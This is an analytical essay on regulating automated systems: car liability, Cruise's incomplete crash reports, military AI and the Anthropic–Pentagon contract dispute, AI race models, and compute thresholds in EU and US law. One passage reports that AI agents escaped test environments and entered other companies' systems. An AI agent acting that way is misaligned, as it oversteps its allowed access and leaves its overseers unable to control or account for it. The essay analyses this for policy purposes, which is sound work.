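Human drivers meeting each other use a care level of 0.61, whatever the share of automated cars. They take less care when they meet an automated car because it will probably avoid the crash, an effect economists call moral hazard. At a 50% share, the chance of a crash between a human-driven and an automated car would be 5.1% if humans kept their care at 0.61. Their lower care cancels about a fifth of the improvement over two humans meeting. As automated cars spread, the maker at first buys better sensors, because more of its cars are exposed to crashes, and humans take even less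 care. Di and colleagues find that both trends reverse slightly once the share passes about 70%, when further spending on sensors no longer saves the maker enough in crash costs.

A lawmaker that chooses k well is stricter with human drivers while automated cars are rare and stricter with the cars once they make up more than half of traffic. Above that share, the best rule in the paper's simulations makes the cars more careful and human drivers less careful than equal treatment does, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that a good liability rule helps to prevent moral hazard. This happens because the rule minimises total cost, and care costs less to get from sensors than from people.

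Di and colleagues also model how public reaction to crashes limits sales of automated cars. If the law is five times as strict with automated cars as with human drivers, the cars' share settles at 36%. If it is five times as strict with human drivers instead, the share settles at only 28%, because the maker spends less on sensors and the extra crashes put buyers off. A maker that resists strict liability might therefore be making a commercial mistake, at least if the public learns about the crashes.

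Other variations give worse results. When the maker cares mostly about the cost of sensors, its cars are less careful than humans, and the roads become more dangerous until the cars make up about 40% of traffic. Separate lanes for automated cars also raise the total crash rate when the cars' share of traffic is below 60%, because the maker no longer has to worry about human drivers in those lanes and fits cheaper sensors.

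The model's numbers are much less trustworthy than its mechanisms. Di and colleagues based the human crash rate on a study that recorded 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, but they give this rate as 0.08 instead of 0.008. The equations above produce 0.076, so humans in the model crash about nine times as often as in the study. The model also has only one car maker and no cars that share the driving with a person.

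Its most important assumption for this comparison is that whoever divides the costs knows how careful each side was. When the car has no driver, the company holds most of that information.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The car had not detected that anyone was there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

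Cruise reported the crash to three agencies the next day. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services, was one of them.

| Agency | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it got the full video | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, both without the dragging | 3 October | $1.5 million |
| California DMV | A video that ended at the first stop, by the DMV's account | 13 October | Suspension of driverless permits |
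| CPUC | That the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance | 19 October | $112,500 |

Cruise disputes the DMV's account. It told CalMatters (2023) that it had played the complete video several times at the meeting, but the California Highway Patrol, which was also there, backed the DMV. A review that Cruise commissioned found that staff had played or tried to play the full video for officials, and that connection problems had probably disrupted playback in three meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reported that the company wanted to "let the video speak for itself", and the reviewers criticised its "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure.

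Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse, because NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, first within a day and again after ten days. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement with Cruise, records that the reports of 3 and 11 October both left out the dragging. The first report to include it came on 3 November, ten days after the DMV suspended the permits. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

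This is a case of hidden knowledge, but the knowledge was only partly hidden. NHTSA had the video before Cruise filed its first written report. The DMV then learned about the dragging from NHTSA, as Bloomberg News reported, and asked Cruise for the footage. The CPUC got it only by formally requesting data, according to a sworn statement by its analyst, Dilgassa (2023). The omission came out within days because Cruise dealt with several agencies and two of them shared information. If there had been only one regulator, with a bad video connection, the written report might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

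The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum it could, $7,500 for each of 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to filing a false report, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it keeps to a three-year agreement. Altogether the fines come to about $2.1 million, or about $2,200 for each of the 950 cars Cruise recalled after the crash (Newsday). That looks small for a company whose business depended on public confidence in those cars. The suspension was a much heavier sanction, since it stopped commercial service until Cruise could satisfy the DMV that it had fixed the problems.

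NHTSA's settlement with Cruise looks more like continuing supervision than a fine. For at least two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on where its cars ran, what had changed in their software, which traffic laws they had broken and how they performed against the company's own safety benchmarks. Some approval systems would have required much of this before allowing the cars on the road.

### Would approval first have gone better?

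The Cruise crash does not clearly support approval before sale, because California already required permits. The CPUC had approved round-the-clock driverless service on 10 August, less than two months before the crash, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. Neither the state's advance approval nor the federal system, which had no such requirement, caught the fault. A demanding safety case might have included a person trapped under the car, but it might also have missed this, since people tend to think of an event like a pedestrian being thrown there by another car only after it has happened.

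The permit did give the DMV a quick way to stop the cars. The DMV suspended it 22 days after the crash, with immediate effect, and could have acted sooner if it had known the full story. The software recall came about a month after the crash. Until the suspension or the recall, every Cruise car on the road might have made the same mistake. Unlike older vehicle defects, one bad decision in shared software affects a whole fleet at once, although the maker can also correct every car at once.

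Requiring approval before sale causes delay. Britain passed its Act in May 2024 and will need more than three years to bring it fully into force, and the UN's global regulation took about ten. If automated cars are safer, people die in the meantime in crashes that the cars would have avoided, and no agency gets a report linking those deaths to the delay. In Di and colleagues' baseline, raising the share of automated cars from 10% to 50% cuts the crash rate by more than a fifth. The delay is worthwhile if it keeps out cars like those in their cheap-sensor case, which make the roads worse as they spread.

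Some things can also be learned only from use on the road, so a regulator that forbids use until it has enough evidence may wait a long time for it. Approval systems now try to address this by monitoring vehicles after sale. The American system has added crash reports and, for Zoox, a capped fleet under supervision. The two approaches are closer than "approve first" and "recall later" suggest, and a limited fleet with compulsory reporting seems to me the best part of either.

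Approval and recall both depend on what firms disclose, because the maker writes both the safety case and the crash report. Approval gives a firm some reason to be thorough, since a gap in its safety case risks a longer wait. A firm whose cars are already earning money can keep them running by leaving something out. Even so, approval doesn't help with a fault that the maker has not found or has decided to hide.

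Crash statistics can't settle the question yet, because Britain has no authorised self-driving cars to compare with the American fleets. Even with more data, a difference in crash rates between countries would also reflect their roads, weather, speeds and reporting rules, and companies' choices about where to launch. Recall totals are a worse measure, because a high number may mean bad cars or an alert regulator. A comparison by Di and colleagues shows how easily crash rates can mislead. It sets 69 human crashes in 8,295 incidents beside 25 collisions in 9,359 "disengagements", when a person had to take over from a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The second rate is about a third of the first, but the denominators count different kinds of event. A better test would compare the same model of car before and after a change in the law, or in similar cities on either side of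 a border.

### Levels of automation as a threshold

Engineers usually sort automated driving into levels defined by the standards body SAE. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within certain areas or conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

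Legal duties change with these levels. NHTSA's crash reporting starts at Level 2. The UN regulations apply to systems that do the driving themselves, and British authorisation depends on a legal "self-driving test". According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles*, the test requires that the maker intend a feature of the vehicle to let it travel autonomously, and that the vehicle be capable of doing so safely and legally.

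This works as a capability threshold, but an odd one, because the levels describe who is responsible for watching the road, not how well the car drives. A poor Level 4 system can be more dangerous than a good Level 2 system with an attentive driver. The threshold also depends partly on what the maker says the car is for. A company could sell a very capable system as driver assistance, tell customers to keep watching the road, and avoid the stricter regime, even if it knows many of them will stop watching. The moral hazard in Di and colleagues' model would then affect the car's own driver as well as the drivers around it.

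NHTSA's lower reporting threshold is a sensible precaution against this. It gives the regulator crash data on systems that their makers still call assistance, so the agency can see how people use them before deciding which ones need approval.

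## Military AI: the state as rule-maker, customer and competitor

Zhang and colleagues put the regulator in the lead in military uses mainly because some military errors would leave nobody able to correct them, whereas a car maker can recall a whole fleet after one crash. Nuclear command is the clearest example. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If software had passed the warning straight to the launch crews, a later rule about better sensors might have come too late.

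Firms also have too little reason to prevent such errors by themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier worth $10 billion sells warning software with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the supplier can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 million. It would refuse to spend $20 million on a fix that halved the risk, although the fix would save everyone else about $5 billion on average. Liability can't make the supplier bear the rest of the loss, so somebody has to require the fix in advance.

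This is a good argument for a regulator whose aim is to reduce risk. In military AI, though, the state writes the rules, buys and uses the systems, and competes with other states that are building their own.

### A rule-maker that wants the weapon

The US government has been open about its other aims. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

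The earlier worked example can show how such aims affect the case for regulator leadership. In it, a firm chose a scale x, the regulator chose a strictness s, and each unit of scale caused harm h. Suppose the state also gains v from each unit because the system is useful in war. Its loss is then x(h − v − s) + s²/2, so it acts like a regulator that believes the harm per unit is only h − v.

Take h = 11 and v = 5. The harm that the rules fail to remove is x(h − s).

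| Who leads, and what the state wants | Strictness | Scale | Harm left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| State leads and cares only about harm and the cost of its rules | 5.67 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| State leads and also wants the system | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Firm leads and the state also wants the system | 2 | 2 | 18 |

When the state leads, almost eight times as much harm remains if it wants the system as if it doesn't. A state that wants the system would also rather follow, because by its own measure its loss is 10 when it follows and 12 when it leads. Moving first gives the leader more influence over the outcome, which helps the public only to the extent that the leader wants what the public wants.

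The v in this example can have a legitimate basis, since a soldier killed by a drone because the defence against it was stuck in a review is also a safety failure. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The order asks for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and stops services from repeating a review of the same system and use unless something material has changed. Some of this is good administration. But v probably rises whenever a rival state gets stronger, so the state may be least willing to impose strict rules when the systems are most dangerous.

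### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a policy that the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) applies to itself. Directive 3000.09 dates from November 2012, and the latest revision listed by the Congressional Research Service (2026) is from January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

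All US weapon systems go through testing and legal review. Under the Defense Department's 2023 directive, autonomous weapons that fit no exemption also need a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment, as Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains.

| Stage | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
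| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |

The exemptions are wide. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a staffed base or ship. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

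The early review eases the commitment problem, because refusing a weapon is much easier before the department has paid for it and units are waiting for it. But every reviewer works for the organisation that wants the weapon, and nobody outside it has to agree. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help programmes through the process, but no major new limits.

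The 2023 version may not last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

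A yearly review helps a rule keep up with technology, but it also gives the department a chance each year to relax it. The rule's reach also depends on its definitions. If a language model sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and a person approves each one, the system seems to count as a semi-autonomous weapon, or may not count as a weapon at all, even if the person has only a few seconds for each decision. CSIS wants to treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, while Just Security prefers tighter definitions of the existing terms.

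### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In 2026 it tried to add limits of its own. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over a new Pentagon platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label the company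 a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations followed on 3 March under two different laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. (Michael's post also carries one of the three approvals that an autonomous weapon needs before development, so the overlap of roles is not just theoretical.)

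Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. The exceptions it wanted concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations, according to its statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

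The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). The department objected to a private company setting limits beyond the law. Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December, the company had said the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage policy itself. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a military dependent on a product can't plan properly if the vendor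 reserves control over lawful uses of it.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and they reached opposite results because the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
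| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The California court also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. It noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the federal appeals court in Washington treated the narrower question of motive. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, even if the supplier means well. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract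 allowed.

So the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). That day Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

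### The dispute as a contract game

The following game uses invented numbers and covers only bargaining power, not the law. A supplier's model is worth 10 to the buyer without limits and 7 with them. A rival's model, which comes without limits, is worth w. The supplier earns 4 from the contract, but if it sold without limits it would lose 6 through damage to its reputation and harm it would feel responsible for. It would therefore rather lose the sale than drop the limits.

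If the supplier moves first and offers its model with limits, the buyer accepts when w is below 7 and goes to the rival when it is above 7. The supplier can impose a limit only if its model's advantage over the rival's is greater than the buyer's loss from the limit. Hegseth made this point at the February meeting, when he praised Claude's capabilities but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

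The buyer can also move first, as the department did with its January order. Suppose w is 5. If the buyer refuses all limits, it loses this supplier and gets 5 from the rival instead of 7. But a supplier that loses only 2 by selling without limits will give in, since it still keeps 2 of its 4, and the buyer then gets 10. Across many similar negotiations, refusing limits leaves the buyer better off on average if more than 40% of suppliers give in. So a government might rationally give up a good product over a clause that forbids things it says it doesn't want to do.

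A penalty also changes the supplier's choice. Giving in leaves this supplier with −2, so it should accept any contract if refusing would leave it with less than that. Anthropic refused despite possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to evidence it gave the appeals court (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Perhaps it thought giving in would be even worse, or it expected the courts to lift the penalty.

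The department's two threats make sense at different values of w. The buyer has reason to compel the supplier if no rival comes close, and to drop it if a good rival is available. Once there is a good rival, also punishing the supplier gains the buyer nothing in this contract, though it may deter other suppliers from asking for limits. The California court concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court's majority accepted a different reason, the fear of hidden restrictions, which the game leaves out.

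That fear matters because each side lacks information about the other. In most of the earlier models, the regulator can't see what the developer does. Here, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and the California court described Anthropic's usage limits as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. If the department broke them in secret, the company would probably never know. The department can't read a model's weights to find out what it will refuse to do. But it tests each new model before use, and Anthropic can't alter a model once it is deployed, so a hidden restriction would have to get through those tests.

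I think the supplier had a better case for its limit on autonomous weapons than for its limit on surveillance. A developer knows more than its customer about how often its model fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons gives the department information it ought to want and could check with its own tests. The limit on surveillance depends more on what the law should allow, and a software company has no special authority over that. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit when the department can rewrite some of the rules itself, including Directive 3000.09. A spokesman's assurance is weaker still, because the department loses little by changing its mind.

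If the law doesn't limit how the military uses AI, suppliers can't easily fill the gap by all insisting on limits themselves. Suppose the military values one supplier's model at 7 with limits, and a rival's at 6 with limits and 9 without. If both firms insist on limits, the military chooses the first model and the limits hold. But the rival can then win the contract by dropping its limits, much as a developer gains by cutting corners in a commercial race. An act of Congress would bind the military whichever supplier it chose.

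### What rivals know about each other

Competition between states, unlike a dispute over one contract, raises the question of whether rivals would be safer if they knew more about each other's progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that such openness can intensify a race.

In their model, teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

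The model has three conditions. In the first, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows the capabilities of all teams. With two teams and μ = 1.5, the equilibrium safety levels and average risks of disaster are as follows.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
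|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(2e) | 25% | 0% |
| Its own capability | c/(1 + e) | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the rival, divided by e | 52% | 30% |

The last formula comes from the leader's need to keep its rival from overtaking. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the rival could win with any safety level below 0.2. The rival would do so, because at full enmity it gets nothing from losing. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety level to 0.1, because the rival then cannot overtake it even with a safety level of zero. The chance of disaster is then 90%.

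Most of the increase in the table comes from teams learning about themselves. A team that knows it is weak gives up safety to compensate, which a team that knows nothing has no reason to do. But states usually know a good deal about their own programmes, so the comparison between the second and third rows matters more for policy. The difference between those rows is small, and its direction depends on enmity. Learning about the rival adds 2 percentage points of risk at e = 1 and removes about 4 at e = 0.5, and both effects are far smaller than that of halving the enmity.

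The risk in individual cases can also differ widely from the average. Suppose e = 1 and the leader's capability is 1.2. If each side knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk is 40%, however strong the rival is. If both sides then learn the rival's capability, the risk rises to 90% if the rival is at 1.1 and falls to 10% if it is at 0.3.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model these opposing effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a better score improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race more decisive when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier studied the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In the 2024 model, learning about a rival reduces danger when the two teams turn out to be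 far apart and increases it when they turn out to be close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is decisive enough. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves.

Much depends on how decisive military AI is. If a rival can copy a better targeting program within months, a small lead matters little and openness should help. A small lead would matter much more if it produced a system that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they could respond. Nobody knows which case future systems will resemble, and a government that believes it faces the second will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

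A state can't keep its rivals reassured for long by revealing its progress only when it is far ahead, because a rival that understands this policy will infer from silence that the race is close. States could more safely share information that doesn't reveal who is ahead, such as how an accident happened or how to test a system for a known fault. Both race models are about knowledge of capabilities, so the dangers they describe don't apply directly to that kind of exchange.

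### What secrecy does to the evidence

Researchers have little data to test any of this. Nobody outside government can check most of what the military does with AI, and the race models use invented distributions partly because the real ones are classified.

The documented cases overstate how often suppliers resist the department's terms. Much of what the public knows about the Anthropic negotiations came out because the company sued and the court quoted the emails. A supplier that accepted the same terms without complaint left no such record. Advice to the department can be just as hard to see. In November 2026 a federal judge called Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology that Elon Musk helps to lead, "entirely opaque and closed to the public" (IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026)).

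A lack of publicly known failures is also weak evidence of safety. If each serious failure had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, five failures would all stay hidden 59% of the time. Car makers have to report crashes to an agency that doesn't sell cars. In military AI, the organisation that receives the reports also ordered the system and may be using it in a war. It also has a legitimate reason to hide some of the system's failures from the enemy. Inspectors with security clearance who answered to Congress could examine the failures without publishing them. They would need to be outside the department's chain of command to avoid the pressures faced by the officials who sign the reviews.

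## Legal thresholds: the EU AI Act and US state laws

Lawmakers regulating civilian AI have to publish the point at which stricter duties begin, unlike in much of military AI. The EU, California and New York all define that point at least partly by training compute, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is only a proxy for capability, but developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Regulators need a measure like that if they want to commit to a rule in advance.

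### The European line at 10^25

The EU AI Act has two layers of duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, according to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

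The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's official online text of *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the model under an open-source licence.

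A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception, but the European Commission's *Article 52* puts the burden of proof on the provider. This is sensible when the provider holds most of the evidence. Arguing for an exception gives the provider little extra time, because if the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

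The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria begin with the model's number of parameters, data and training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The threshold therefore mainly determines who has to make the case, which is the provider for a model above it and the Commission for one below.

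One weakness is that the standard of "the most advanced models" shifts as new models are released. A model that can help somebody attack a hospital's computers keeps that ability when a better model comes out, but its provider can then argue more easily that it no longer belongs in the top group. That argument would be more reasonable if defences had improved in the meantime.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

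The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists requests for information, access to a model for evaluation, compulsory risk reduction, fines, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the first choice and these powers as a backup if the dialogues aren't enough.

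The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For larger companies, the maximum is about eleven days' turnover, which some might treat as a cost of doing business. As with Cruise's permits, the power to take the product off the market is probably the bigger threat.

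The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks.

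On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and got into other companies' systems. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said both had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, which is a problem for any rule that relies on their reports.

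By early December, the Commission's only known enforcement steps under these powers were requests for information. The Commission says it will begin this way, so the requests show little about whether it will go further. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also objected that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much compute they used.

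The Commission is building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it may not have enough people to use them. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found its planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### State laws in America

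California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. They also use revenue to determine which companies have the most obligations.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue line | None | $500 million a year for the fullest duties | $500 million a year |
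| Main duties | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
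| Start | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois' SB 315 adds a requirement for outside audits from 2028. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

The EU has moved first on content by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks, whether or not they would have chosen to. California lets each developer decide what to promise in its safety framework and then holds it to those promises. This is closer to a firm-led arrangement, although the state requires developers to publish the framework. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million (3% of turnover) in the EU, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

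New York changed its definition of a large developer before its law took effect. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 defined one as a developer that had spent more than $100 million on compute, but the amended law uses revenue instead. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing on sale could train a very powerful model and exceed the spending threshold while falling below the revenue threshold.

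Some jurisdictions can also update their compute thresholds faster than others. The Commission must update the European threshold when technology makes it obsolete, and can do so by delegated act, without a new law. In California, a state department will recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The EU's amending law of July 2026 delayed the duties for many high-risk systems but did not change the 10^25 threshold.

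### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress had not overridden these state laws by the end of November 2026. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 then created a task force at the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state rules would give way to federal ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

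GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, telling a panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, answered that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses.

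The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could have threatened the audits in Illinois. But on 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trahan's party, the Democrats, will control both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that the states may still move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

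### Two models on either side of a line

A compute threshold can put the wrong model under the stricter rules. In a hypothetical example, two models try to break into a protected computer network. Model A took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Model B took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer later used another 10^24 FLOP to train it to find security holes.

| | Model A | Model B at release | Model B after more training |
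|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Chance of success in one attempt | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | 40% | 26% | 89% |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | 99% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Presumed to have systemic risk in the EU | Yes | No | No |
| Above the line in California or New York | No | No | No |

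After the extra training, Model B is four times as likely as Model A to succeed in a single attempt, but it is still below the European line. Even without that training, a user who runs it 100 times is more likely to get in than one who runs Model A 10 times. (The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can tell when one has worked, which is fairly realistic for hacking.)

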